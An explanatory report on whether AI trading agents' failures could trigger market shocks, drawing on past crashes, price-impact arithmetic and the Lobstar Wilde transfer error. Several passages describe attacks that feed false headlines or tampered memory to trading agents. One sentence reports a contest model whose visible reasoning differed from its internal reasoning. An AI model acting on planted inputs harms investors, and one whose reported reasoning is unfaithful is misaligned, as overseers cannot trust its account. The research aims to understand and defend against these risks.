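# Can failures of AI agents cause financial market shocks?

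## How an agent's failure could reach market prices

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, operate computers and research investments, and some investors now let them buy and sell shares. Central banks and market regulators have therefore begun to ask whether an agent's mistake or misbehaviour could cause a market shock, meaning a sudden price move or loss of liquidity far outside the market's normal range.

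An AI agent's failure could in principle cause a market shock, because agents can send the same kinds of order as ordinary trading software, which has contributed to shocks such as the 2010 Flash Crash. There is much less evidence that agents have contributed to one. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that writes standards for wholesale markets, described many of the wider risks as "forward-looking" and uncertain. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator (AFM), treats trading between agents as a possible future scenario. The most dramatic crashes involving AI agents have happened in simulations. News about AI has moved real share prices a good deal, but a fall caused by investors reading about a new product is not evidence of what happens when an agent fails.

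### Agents, orders and prices

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act through the software around its model. In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) described agentic systems as able to "autonomously chain together sequences of actions". A trading agent runs this chain in a loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, breaks the loop into steps: the agent takes in market information, stores what has happened before, reasons about what to do, trades, and adjusts to the result.

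*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an LLM agent's failures are harder to foresee than those of an older trading algorithm. Programmers write an ordinary algorithm's rules, and a tested version responds the same way to the same inputs. Nobody has written down an LLM agent's logic, and the agent may decide differently on identical inputs. It also carries beliefs in its memory from one session to the next.

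The price of a share on an exchange depends on the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell it. Suppose the book holds offers to buy 200 shares at $20.00, 300 at $19.90 and 500 at $19.00. A trader who sells 1,000 shares at once, at whatever price is available, uses up all three offers, and the last shares sell at $19.00, 5% below the first. If there had been offers to buy 5,000 shares at $20.00, the same sale would not have changed the price.

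Those two books differ in liquidity, which is how much anyone can buy or sell without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously quote both a buying and a selling price. They can withdraw when trading becomes risky, so liquidity may vanish just when sellers need it. Volatility is the typical size of price changes over a given period. A share with a daily volatility of 2% commonly ends the day within about 2% of where it began.

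### Four routes from a failure to a price

A trading agent can place bad orders, such as buying the wrong share, ordering far too many shares, or selling in response to a fall that its own selling caused. FMSB describes a scenario of this kind in which two corporate bond dealers each run an agent that adjusts its quotes by learning from its own results. One agent mistakes a short-term price move caused by its own trades for a signal and trades faster, which pushes the price further. If the agents have similar designs, they may also withdraw their quotes at the same moment.

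The example is hypothetical, and the trading systems that FMSB describes have safeguards against it outside the AI. Price collars block orders too far from the current price, and caps limit the size of each order and of the total position. With such limits, a single faulty agent can lose its owner money without disturbing anyone else. Not every design includes them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, checked the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the language model. As released, none of the seven could send orders to a broker either, so anyone using one for live trading would have to build that connection and could add limits there.

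False information can move prices even when every trading system works as its makers intended. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a US technology company, cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. According to AFM, an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted in April 2025 that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500, the main index of large US shares, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, then lost that gain when the White House denied the story.

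Agents could make such episodes worse because they can write plausible falsehoods with little effort, and because agents that read the same news feed can all act on one falsehood within seconds. Wang and Saxena gave the fake Emulex press release from 2000 to three current LLMs, and all three sold their whole position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided the same way, a single fake headline caused a crash in every run. In one test that Ren and colleagues report, 69% of the false news items that researchers aimed at a trading agent reached its decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The harm can also come days later, when people are unlikely to check the original headline. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's memory on the first day. The agent buys 2,000 Nvidia shares on the third day and 1,000 more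 on the fifth.

An agent can do damage without trading or persuading anyone if it breaks or attacks computer systems that markets depend on, such as those of an exchange, a broker or a cloud provider that many banks share. Breeden named agents' cyber capabilities as her "most proximate financial stability concern" and urged authorities to assign a higher probability to disruption that hits many firms at once. Such disruption can also happen without malice or AI, as in 2024, when a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a security company, caused widespread disruption. The effect on prices is indirect. Market makers who cannot see their own positions stop quoting, fewer orders remain in the order book, and orders that would barely affect the price on a normal day start to move it.

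Finally, a failure can change how much income investors expect a company to earn, and therefore what they think its shares are worth. If a company's agent leaks customers' data or wrecks a client's systems, investors may expect lost contracts, lawsuits and tighter rules, and value the company and others that sell similar products less. The fall in share prices can be reasonable and happen while trading systems work normally, but it can still spread. The Bank of England judged in April 2026, as Breeden recalled, that the consequences of a fall in AI-related asset prices could well increase, because borrowing to pay for AI infrastructure was rising rapidly. Share prices may also fall when an agent works well and threatens an older business, but that fall is caused by AI's success rather than its failure.

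Ng (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Risk and Financial Management* that Wang and Saxena cite, sorts AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error-cascade and disinformation crashes. Judging by the names alone, herding and error cascades work through trading orders, and disinformation works through what agents read. The scheme has no obvious place for an exchange outage or a company's loss of reputation.

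Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring one's own information and following other traders. Agents that run on the same model and read the same headline may all sell without watching each other. This is correlated behaviour rather than herding, although the two look the same on the order book.

Many of the ways an agent's failure could reach market prices predate AI. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) lists causes of very short crashes from earlier research, including human error, feedback loops between trading programs, and "fleeting liquidity", meaning offers that disappear before anyone can trade on them. It cites one estimate that links fleeting liquidity to 38% of such crashes between 2006 and 2011. The US Securities and Exchange Commission attributed most of them to human error and similar causes. An AI agent can make the error instead of a person, and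 the feedback loops and fleeting liquidity remain.

### How far an order moves the price

Price impact is the price change that an order, or a run of orders, causes. Traders usually split a large order into many small pieces, and for orders of that kind a simple rule gives the average impact:

impact ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives the price move as Y × daily volatility × the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. Y is a constant that researchers estimate from data, usually between 0.5 and 1. If Y is 1, daily volatility is 2%, and the order equals 10% of the shares traded in a day, the price moves by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%.

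The best support for the rule comes from Japan. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange to measure how an order's price impact grows with its size. An exact square-root relationship has an exponent of 0.5. Across 2,299 samples of liquid shares, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for limited data. The average Y was 0.842, which would lower the figure in the example to 0.53%.

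*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reports a Y of 0.69 for Apple shares. Its anonymous data lump different traders' orders together, and correcting for that halves the figure to 0.34. The study is by one researcher and covers one stock, and the average impacts it reports correspond to orders of less than 1% of a day's volume, so an order of 10% is well outside the range tested. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) acknowledges that researchers don't agree on why the rule holds.

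With Y = 1, the rule gives these results:

| Order (shares) | Daily volume (shares) | Daily volatility | Price impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.63% |
| 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 1.26% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 2% | 1.41% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 3.54% |

An order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. A thin market makes a bigger difference. The same 100,000 shares that move a busy share by 0.63% move one with a fifth of the volume by 1.41%. If the quieter share is also more volatile, as small companies' shares often are, the move is five to six times the original. An agent's mistake that nobody would notice in Apple's shares could cause the day's main price move in a small company's. The order in the table can also roughly represent the combined sales of many agents.

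By the same arithmetic, an ordinary large order seems unlikely to cause a market shock. A seller would need an order of more than six times a day's volume to push the busy share down by 5%. Much smaller sales can do it when buyers leave. The rule is not a reliable guide in that case, because it averages over orders that traders fed into a working market piece by piece. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that when many agents sell within the same few seconds, their orders form a single flow that market makers cannot offset. The fall in price may then trigger other traders' stop-loss orders, which push the price lower still. It is unknown how many agents this would take on a real exchange. *Fake News, Real Crashes* did not measure it, and Wang and Saxena's experiment placed its 400 agents in a market that the researchers designed.

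### When an agent counts as the cause

Markets move for many reasons, so a fall that follows an agent's failure may be unrelated to it. A claim that the agent caused the fall must meet three conditions. An AI agent must have acted, not just a person or an older program. The action must have reached the market by a route that someone can trace. And prices must have moved more than the day's other news explains.

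Economists check the size of the move with an event study, which compares an asset's return around an event with the return they would have expected without it. The gap is the abnormal return, AR:

AR = R − (α + β × market return)

R is the share's actual return. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate α and β from a period before the event.

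Suppose a software company's agent deletes a client's database, and the company's shares fall 6% on the day the news breaks, while the market falls 2%. If α is 0.1% and β is 1.5, the expected return was 0.1% + 1.5 × (−2%) = −2.9%, and the abnormal return is −6% − (−2.9%) = −3.1%. Nearly half of the fall therefore came from the market. Whether the rest is unusual depends on how much the share's abnormal returns normally vary. If their standard deviation is 1.5%, an abnormal return at least this large in either direction occurs by chance on about one day in 25.

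The formula removes only the market's movement. The −3.1% would also include the effect of a profit warning issued the same morning, so the researcher still has to check the day's news, and minute-by-minute prices help more than closing prices. The method is also less reliable if the agent's failure pulls down the whole market, because the market return then includes the effect the researcher wants to measure.

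Another problem is that daily figures for the whole market cannot show which orders came from an AI system, let alone from one that had failed. This limits the evidence in *Liquidity at the Speed of AI*, in which Nag applied an event study and other tests to 721 daily observations of US share indices, volatility and trading volume between February 2023 and December 2025. Nag found the results "broadly consistent" with the idea that AI amplifies stress in markets.

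The false tariff post of April 2025 meets two of the three conditions. The route from the post to prices is clear, and the index jumped and fell back within minutes, in step with the rumour and its denial. The third condition is not met, because AFM refers to "trading models" in general and identifies no AI agent that wrote the post or traded on it. The episode provides good evidence about false information and fast trading, but very little about AI agents.

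### How far trading firms use agents

In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", and warned that this could change quickly. Her source was FMSB's review of February 2026, which is if anything more cautious about autonomy. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members and gives no percentages. Members most often mentioned AI that supplies an input, such as a price forecast or liquidity estimate, to a larger trading system in which conventional software places the orders. Firms also use AI to draft research reports and choose trading venues. FMSB found no AI that trades with full autonomy and, as far as it understood, firms were not using generative AI, which includes LLMs, directly for trading. In one of its illustrative cases, an LLM turns news into a signal several steps before any order is placed, because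 the model is too slow to be used closer to the order.

FMSB's members have an interest in describing their own controls as sound, but the Dutch regulator came to much the same view in April 2026, writing that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread". Numbers are scarce and mostly old. Global Voices, an Australian policy organisation, cites 2024 figures from Breeden showing that 11% of UK firms surveyed used AI for algorithmic trading and a further 9% planned to within three years. Those figures cover AI in general and don't count agents separately.

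Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster than professionals. Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. FMSB's review covers wholesale markets and leaves out such accounts. Their effect on prices depends on how much money they hold and how similarly they trade. If 150,000 accounts each sold $1,000 of the same share at once, the sales would total $150 million. That is a tenth of a day's trading in a share with daily turnover of $1.5 billion, and five days' trading in one with daily turnover of $30 million.

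## Four shocks from ordinary trading software

Few professional firms let AI agents place orders, so the best evidence of how software failures move prices comes from ordinary trading programs. The Flash Crash of 2010 followed a badly designed sell order placed when traders were already nervous. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital flooded the US stock market with orders that no customer had placed. False headlines in 2013 and 2025 moved US share prices sharply within minutes. None of the programs known to have been involved in these episodes was an AI agent.

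### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated and published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of every trading account active in the market where the fall began.

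That market was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Investors use it to bet on large US shares or to protect themselves against a fall without selling the shares they own. One contract then represented about $50,000 of shares.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe for a market that was "skittish all day", with sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. NBC5 named the seller as Waddell & Reed.

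The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's volume in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that buyers are plentiful. In the three days before the crash, the market averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to complete the order. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, because the market had become so busy. Portfolio insurance, the automated strategy that deepened the crash of 1987, had instead sold more when prices fell.

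Much of that volume came from traders who did not intend to keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell at great speed throughout the day. These accounts made up about 29% of E-mini trading on 6 May, or well over a million contracts, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 at once. They kept their holdings this small by reselling almost immediately, often to one another, which the joint report compared to a game of hot potato. Each resale added to the volume, and the algorithm responded to the volume by selling more.

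At first, the buyers included high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought the falling E-mini and sold the matching shares, or funds that track the index, which carried the fall into the stock market. Then, shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices dropped considerably further as they sold. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm had been selling more than 1,050 contracts every 30 seconds on average.

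At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for cases in which one stop-loss sale sets off the next and there are too few buyers to absorb them. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, so new offers to buy could build up without anyone selling into them. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to make a decision, but trading programs had time to respond. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to its level before the drop.

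Individual shares had no such pause, and some of their strangest prices appeared while the E-mini was already recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many came from small investors, some of whom had stop-loss orders that sold at whatever price was available.

The order appears to have been too small to cause the fall alone, although it produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler testified that it accounted for only about 9% of trading during the fall and that there was no suggestion the seller had done anything wrong, NBC5 reported. The order equalled about 3% of an average day's volume. With daily volatility of 2% and Y set to 1, the square-root rule for price impact predicts a fall of about 0.35% from an order that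 size, less than a tenth of what happened. The rule assumes a working market, so the gap is a rough measure of how far the E-mini had departed from one.

Kirilenko and colleagues identify the buyers' limited capacity as the market's weakness. The accounts they classed as intermediaries, which included both high-frequency traders and slower market makers, never held more than 6,000 contracts net in total, while the sell order was for 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders traded as they had on the previous three days, so the study gives little support to the idea that they caused the crash by suddenly changing strategy. It also gives no support to the expectation that they would cushion a fall. The researchers avoid causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other. Their study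 is not independent confirmation of the joint report, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the study and most of the researchers had worked for the CFTC.

Other researchers, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, emphasise different causes. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormal patterns in the flow of orders hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile before the large order arrived. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the link between the E-mini and funds tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have removed an important group of buyers. Nanex, a market data firm, claimed that the seller never submitted an order that would trade immediately. If so, the algorithm waited for others to buy from it and could hardly have forced the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen disputed this because half of the seller's orders were market orders,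 which trade at once at the best price available. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

Chilton's conclusion that "there was no one culprit" fits this evidence well. The order was probably the trigger, but on a calmer day the same algorithm would have sold more slowly and to more buyers. The algorithm worked as instructed, but its users had not instructed it to stop if the price collapsed.

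### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a malfunctioning program at Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by accident. Knight, one of the largest brokers in the United States, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

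The fault was in an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to whichever exchanges have shares available. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, the router has to count how many it has bought so that it stops at 1,000. Until 2003, Knight used a feature called Power Peg that kept such a count. The firm then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

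In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the servers in stages, beginning on 27 July, and missed one of the eight. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The flag now turned on the new code on seven servers but still turned on Power Peg on the eighth.

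The first signs appeared before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them.

When trading began at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server started sending orders without a working check for when to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, over about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second.

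Knight had several safeguards that did not stop the router. One price limit did not apply to orders that had arrived before the market opened, as these had. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

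Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) mentions reports that people took about 40 minutes to step in. The SEC's more detailed account suggests that the team was working on the problem during that time and made it worse.

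By the time the orders stopped, Knight unintentionally owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value. Within a year its parent company had merged with a rival, GETCO. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control their access to the market. The rule had applied since July 2011, so Knight had failed to comply with existing law. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it sent out live quotes based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed that system but did not review its others.

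The damage to the market was much more contained. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading. According to the CFTC, the swings triggered trading pauses in five stocks. Other investors who traded that morning got worse or better prices than they should have. The SEC's order describes no fall in the market as a whole. One reason may be that Knight was buying some shares and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its errors did not push the market in one direction. If its software had only sold shares, an equally large error could have been far more disruptive.

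### False headlines in 2013 and 2025

The other two shocks began with false news. At about 1:08 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers tweeted from the Associated Press news agency's account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554 in two minutes, a drop of 1%, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Oil fell too, while gold and US government bonds rose, as they often do when investors are frightened. KQED cited a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 had briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The agency soon announced the hack, and by 1:18 p.m. the Dow had fully recovered.

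Experts disagreed about whether people or programs started the selling. The most useful evidence is that the first high-frequency traders reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, according to Eric Hunsader, who ran Nanex and is cited in *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013). Most trading algorithms respond to new data within milliseconds, so Hunsader concluded that people sold first and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in. He estimated that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds, a faster retreat than in 2010.

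Other traders and analysts thought that programs had done most of the selling. Adam Sussman of Tabb Group, a research firm, told Dawn that professional investors would have looked for confirmation from other news services before selling on a single tweet. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, suspected that programs had sold on the tweet itself. One supplier had been helping clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009, so the software to do this existed. A third explanation is that people who saw the tweet may have stopped buying for a second or two, and programs that watch only prices and orders may have sold in response. None of these commentators appears to have had records showing who made each trade, as Kirilenko and colleagues had for 2010, so the 15-second gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated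 trading* rightly points out that the algorithms worked as designed, although people often describe the episode as a system failure.

The false tariff report of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further. US shares were already falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. That morning an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett replied only that the president would decide. According to the Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025), nearly two hours later several accounts on X posted identical messages claiming Hassett had said that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

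Between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., the companies in the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in market value. By 10:41, after the White House denied the story, they had lost $2.5 trillion. These figures, from Dow Jones Market Data, appear in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The index closed the day down only 0.2%.

The often-quoted swing from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% probably overstates the headline's effect. The 4.7% loss came at the opening. By the time the headline spread, most shares were down 2% to 4%, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), so some of the recovery may already have happened. Even so, the rise was several times as large as the fall in 2013. The two reports concerned different things, but the state of the market probably mattered too. Shares were already rising when the hackers' report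 appeared in 2013, whereas investors in 2025 had been losing money and were looking for any sign of relief. The rumour was also believable, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China.

Journalists played a larger part in 2025 than in 2013. About six minutes into the rise, the business channel CNBC mentioned the claim on air while trying to explain why shares were jumping, and then showed it in a banner. The news agency Reuters then ran a story based on CNBC's headline, but later withdrew the story. Poynter, which covers the news industry, published CNBC's explanation that it had been "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". The rumour had moved prices, the price move led CNBC to broadcast the rumour, and the broadcast made it look confirmed.

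Prices began to rise before CNBC mentioned the claim, so some traders must have acted on the posts or on other traders' buying. Programs that scan headlines may well have done some of this early buying. But none of these accounts shows who bought first or how much of the buying was automatic, so less is known about the role of automated trading in 2025 than in 2013.

### What an AI agent would change

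| Case | What it needed to become a shock | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A very large order with no price limit, in a market with few buyers | A five-second pause, after which buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A faulty program with direct access to the market and no automatic limit | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |
| Hacked news account, 2013 | A false report from a trusted source, and traders who sold before checking it | A correction from the Associated Press |
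| Tariff rumour, 2025 | A believable report in a nervous market, and news outlets that repeated it | A denial from the White House |

An AI agent would change some of these conditions much more than others. Using an agent would not by itself make trades larger. The 2010 order was worth $4.1 billion, and Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares on an ordinary day. An agent could do comparable damage only if a firm gave it similar sums or access, or if many smaller agents made the same mistake together. One agent would not make buyers scarce either, but many agents that quote prices could do so by withdrawing at the same moment.

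An agent told to sell $4.1 billion of futures might notice that the price was collapsing and stop, which the 2010 algorithm could not do, or it might decide that finishing the sale mattered more. A risk manager could have read the algorithm's one-line rule in advance and seen that it lacked a price limit, but nobody can inspect an agent's future decisions in the same way. LLMs are also slow by the standards of these markets, so conventional programs would probably still have done the trading in the last seconds before the 2010 pause, even if an agent had placed the original order.

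Companies already use AI agents to write and install software, so an agent might play a part in a failure like Knight's without doing any trading. A competent agent could compare eight servers in seconds and read 97 e-mails before the market opened. It could also misdiagnose the fault, as Knight's staff did, and spread the wrong repair to the other seven servers before anyone could object. A firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders would have contained the loss whether staff or an agent made the mistake. The SEC also thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

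Agents would differ most from ordinary trading software in how they handle false headlines. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on trading algorithms, told Dawn that many programs in 2013 simply counted positive and negative words. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* points out that people should have been better than algorithms at noticing clues in the fake tweet, such as an oddly capitalised "Explosions". An LLM can notice them too, and it can look for a second source, as Sussman expected professional investors to do.

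An agent that can check a story won't necessarily do so before it trades, as Wang and Saxena's test with the fake Emulex press release showed. In 2013, Hunsader complained that too many trading programs behaved alike. Rival firms had at least written those programs separately, whereas agents built on the same model could share its blind spots.

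## AI trading agents that lost or exposed real money

In the best-documented case of an AI agent losing real money, on 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency but sent its entire holding, worth about $440,000 at the quoted price. The price reportedly fell sharply when the stranger sold, then recovered. Agents have also lost money in a live trading contest, though nobody has reported that their trades moved a market. An audit of published trading agents found that they lack basic protections, but it measured the effect on prices only in simulation.

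### A $300 gift that became $440,000

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the loss at about $250,000, a figure from the agent's own post on X. The transaction record showed $441,788, according to Godbole's *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (2026).

Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading services, so it could buy, sell and send tokens without asking him. His descriptions of its instructions differ. In the post-mortem, he wrote that he told it to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* quotes earlier posts in which he told the agent to make no mistakes and said it would document its journey to becoming a millionaire. Pash also advised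 other developers to shape an agent's personality instead of telling it what not to do.

Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, after the agent. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency that earns no income and whose price depends on attention. They gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, and a fee from every trade. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to someone who had asked for money, and mocked that person in public.

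The agent's session crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent's software normally saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash did not trigger that step. In the new session, the agent still had its personality files and could read its old conversations. It picked up its habit of giving money away from these, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens.

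An X user called "treasure David" then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it, roughly 1,400 times the intended amount.

Pash's account is more convincing than the others because it is the most detailed and explains why the agent sent exactly what it owned. However, he is describing his own project, and nobody else appears to have checked the logs. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent misinterpreted the request, whereas Pash says it understood the request but misjudged its own holdings. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) mentions the lost memory but also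 blames a misplaced decimal, without naming a source.

A fixed limit on transfer size or a routine comparison of the balance before and after the purchase would have prevented the loss, however the agent reasoned. An agent that is wrong about its holdings can also lose a lot of money in ordinary trading. Ren and colleagues describe a test called TradeTrap, in which researchers tampered with a trading agent's record of its own state. The agent lost 61% of its money, and its risk controls did not prevent the loss.

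### What the tokens were really worth

The recipient sold the 52 million tokens within about 15 minutes for about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor. That was 9% of their value at the quoted price, $441,788, but nobody had offered to buy that many at that price. The entire supply was worth about $8.8 million by the same calculation, even though quickly selling one-twentieth of it raised only about $40,000.

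The sale therefore pushed the price down, but how far is uncertain. The only figure is a fall of 80%, from a short item in The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Lobstar token price recovers 488% after 52M token mishap* (2026). That doesn't fit the other numbers, because if the price had never fallen by more than 80%, selling every token would have raised at least a fifth of $441,788, or about $88,000. Either the price briefly fell further, or the recipient sold only some of the tokens.

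The recovery is better documented. Pash wrote that the token's total value passed its earlier level within an hour, as people shared the story and traded the token. Godbole reported that by the next day the price had risen 32% in 24 hours. SolanaFloor counted about $42 million of trading in a day and calculated that the tokens sold for $40,000 would by then have been worth almost $550,000. Trading fees helped lift the agent's wallet from its initial $50,000 to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

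Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. One pointed out that the recipient had moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000, which is suggestive but not proof. If the transfer was an error, then an agent's failure moved a market price. The agent made the transfer, a public ledger shows the path from there to the sale, and a quick sale of 5% of all the tokens is enough to explain a steep fall. But the market was tiny, a person made the sale that pushed the price down, and there is no report that the fall spread to any other asset.

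### Agents in brokerage accounts and trading contests

Similar errors could now happen in ordinary investment accounts. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced trading agents for small investors in 2026. Finder read their published terms and found that each company leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, so it would not pay for an agent's bad purchase.

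Coinbase lets customers cap the size of each trade, the kind of limit Lobstar Wilde lacked. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade, but it does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. A separate account limits what one customer can lose, but it does not stop thousands of customers' agents from selling the same share at the same time.

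In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading AI models traded real money in crypto perpetuals, contracts that let traders bet on a cryptocurrency's price, often with borrowed money. For each decision, a model gave the trade, its size, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. According to Ren and colleagues, most of the models lost money over the short season, and their stated confidence did not predict their results. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

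The survey reports no effect of these trades on market prices, and a large effect is unlikely in the biggest crypto markets. Under the square-root rule for price impact, an order of about $11 million would move a market with daily turnover of $10 billion and daily volatility of 3% by only 0.1%. A far smaller order can move the price of a small token, as happened with LOBSTAR.

Most other tests of trading agents use live prices but imaginary money, so their losses cannot move a market. They do suggest that real losses would not be surprising. In DeepFund, only one of nine models made a profit over 24 trading days in which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. Results on past data look better, partly because the model's training data may include what happened next. One study that Ren and colleagues cite found that agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% in tests on periods after the model's training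 data ended.

### An audit of 15 trading agents

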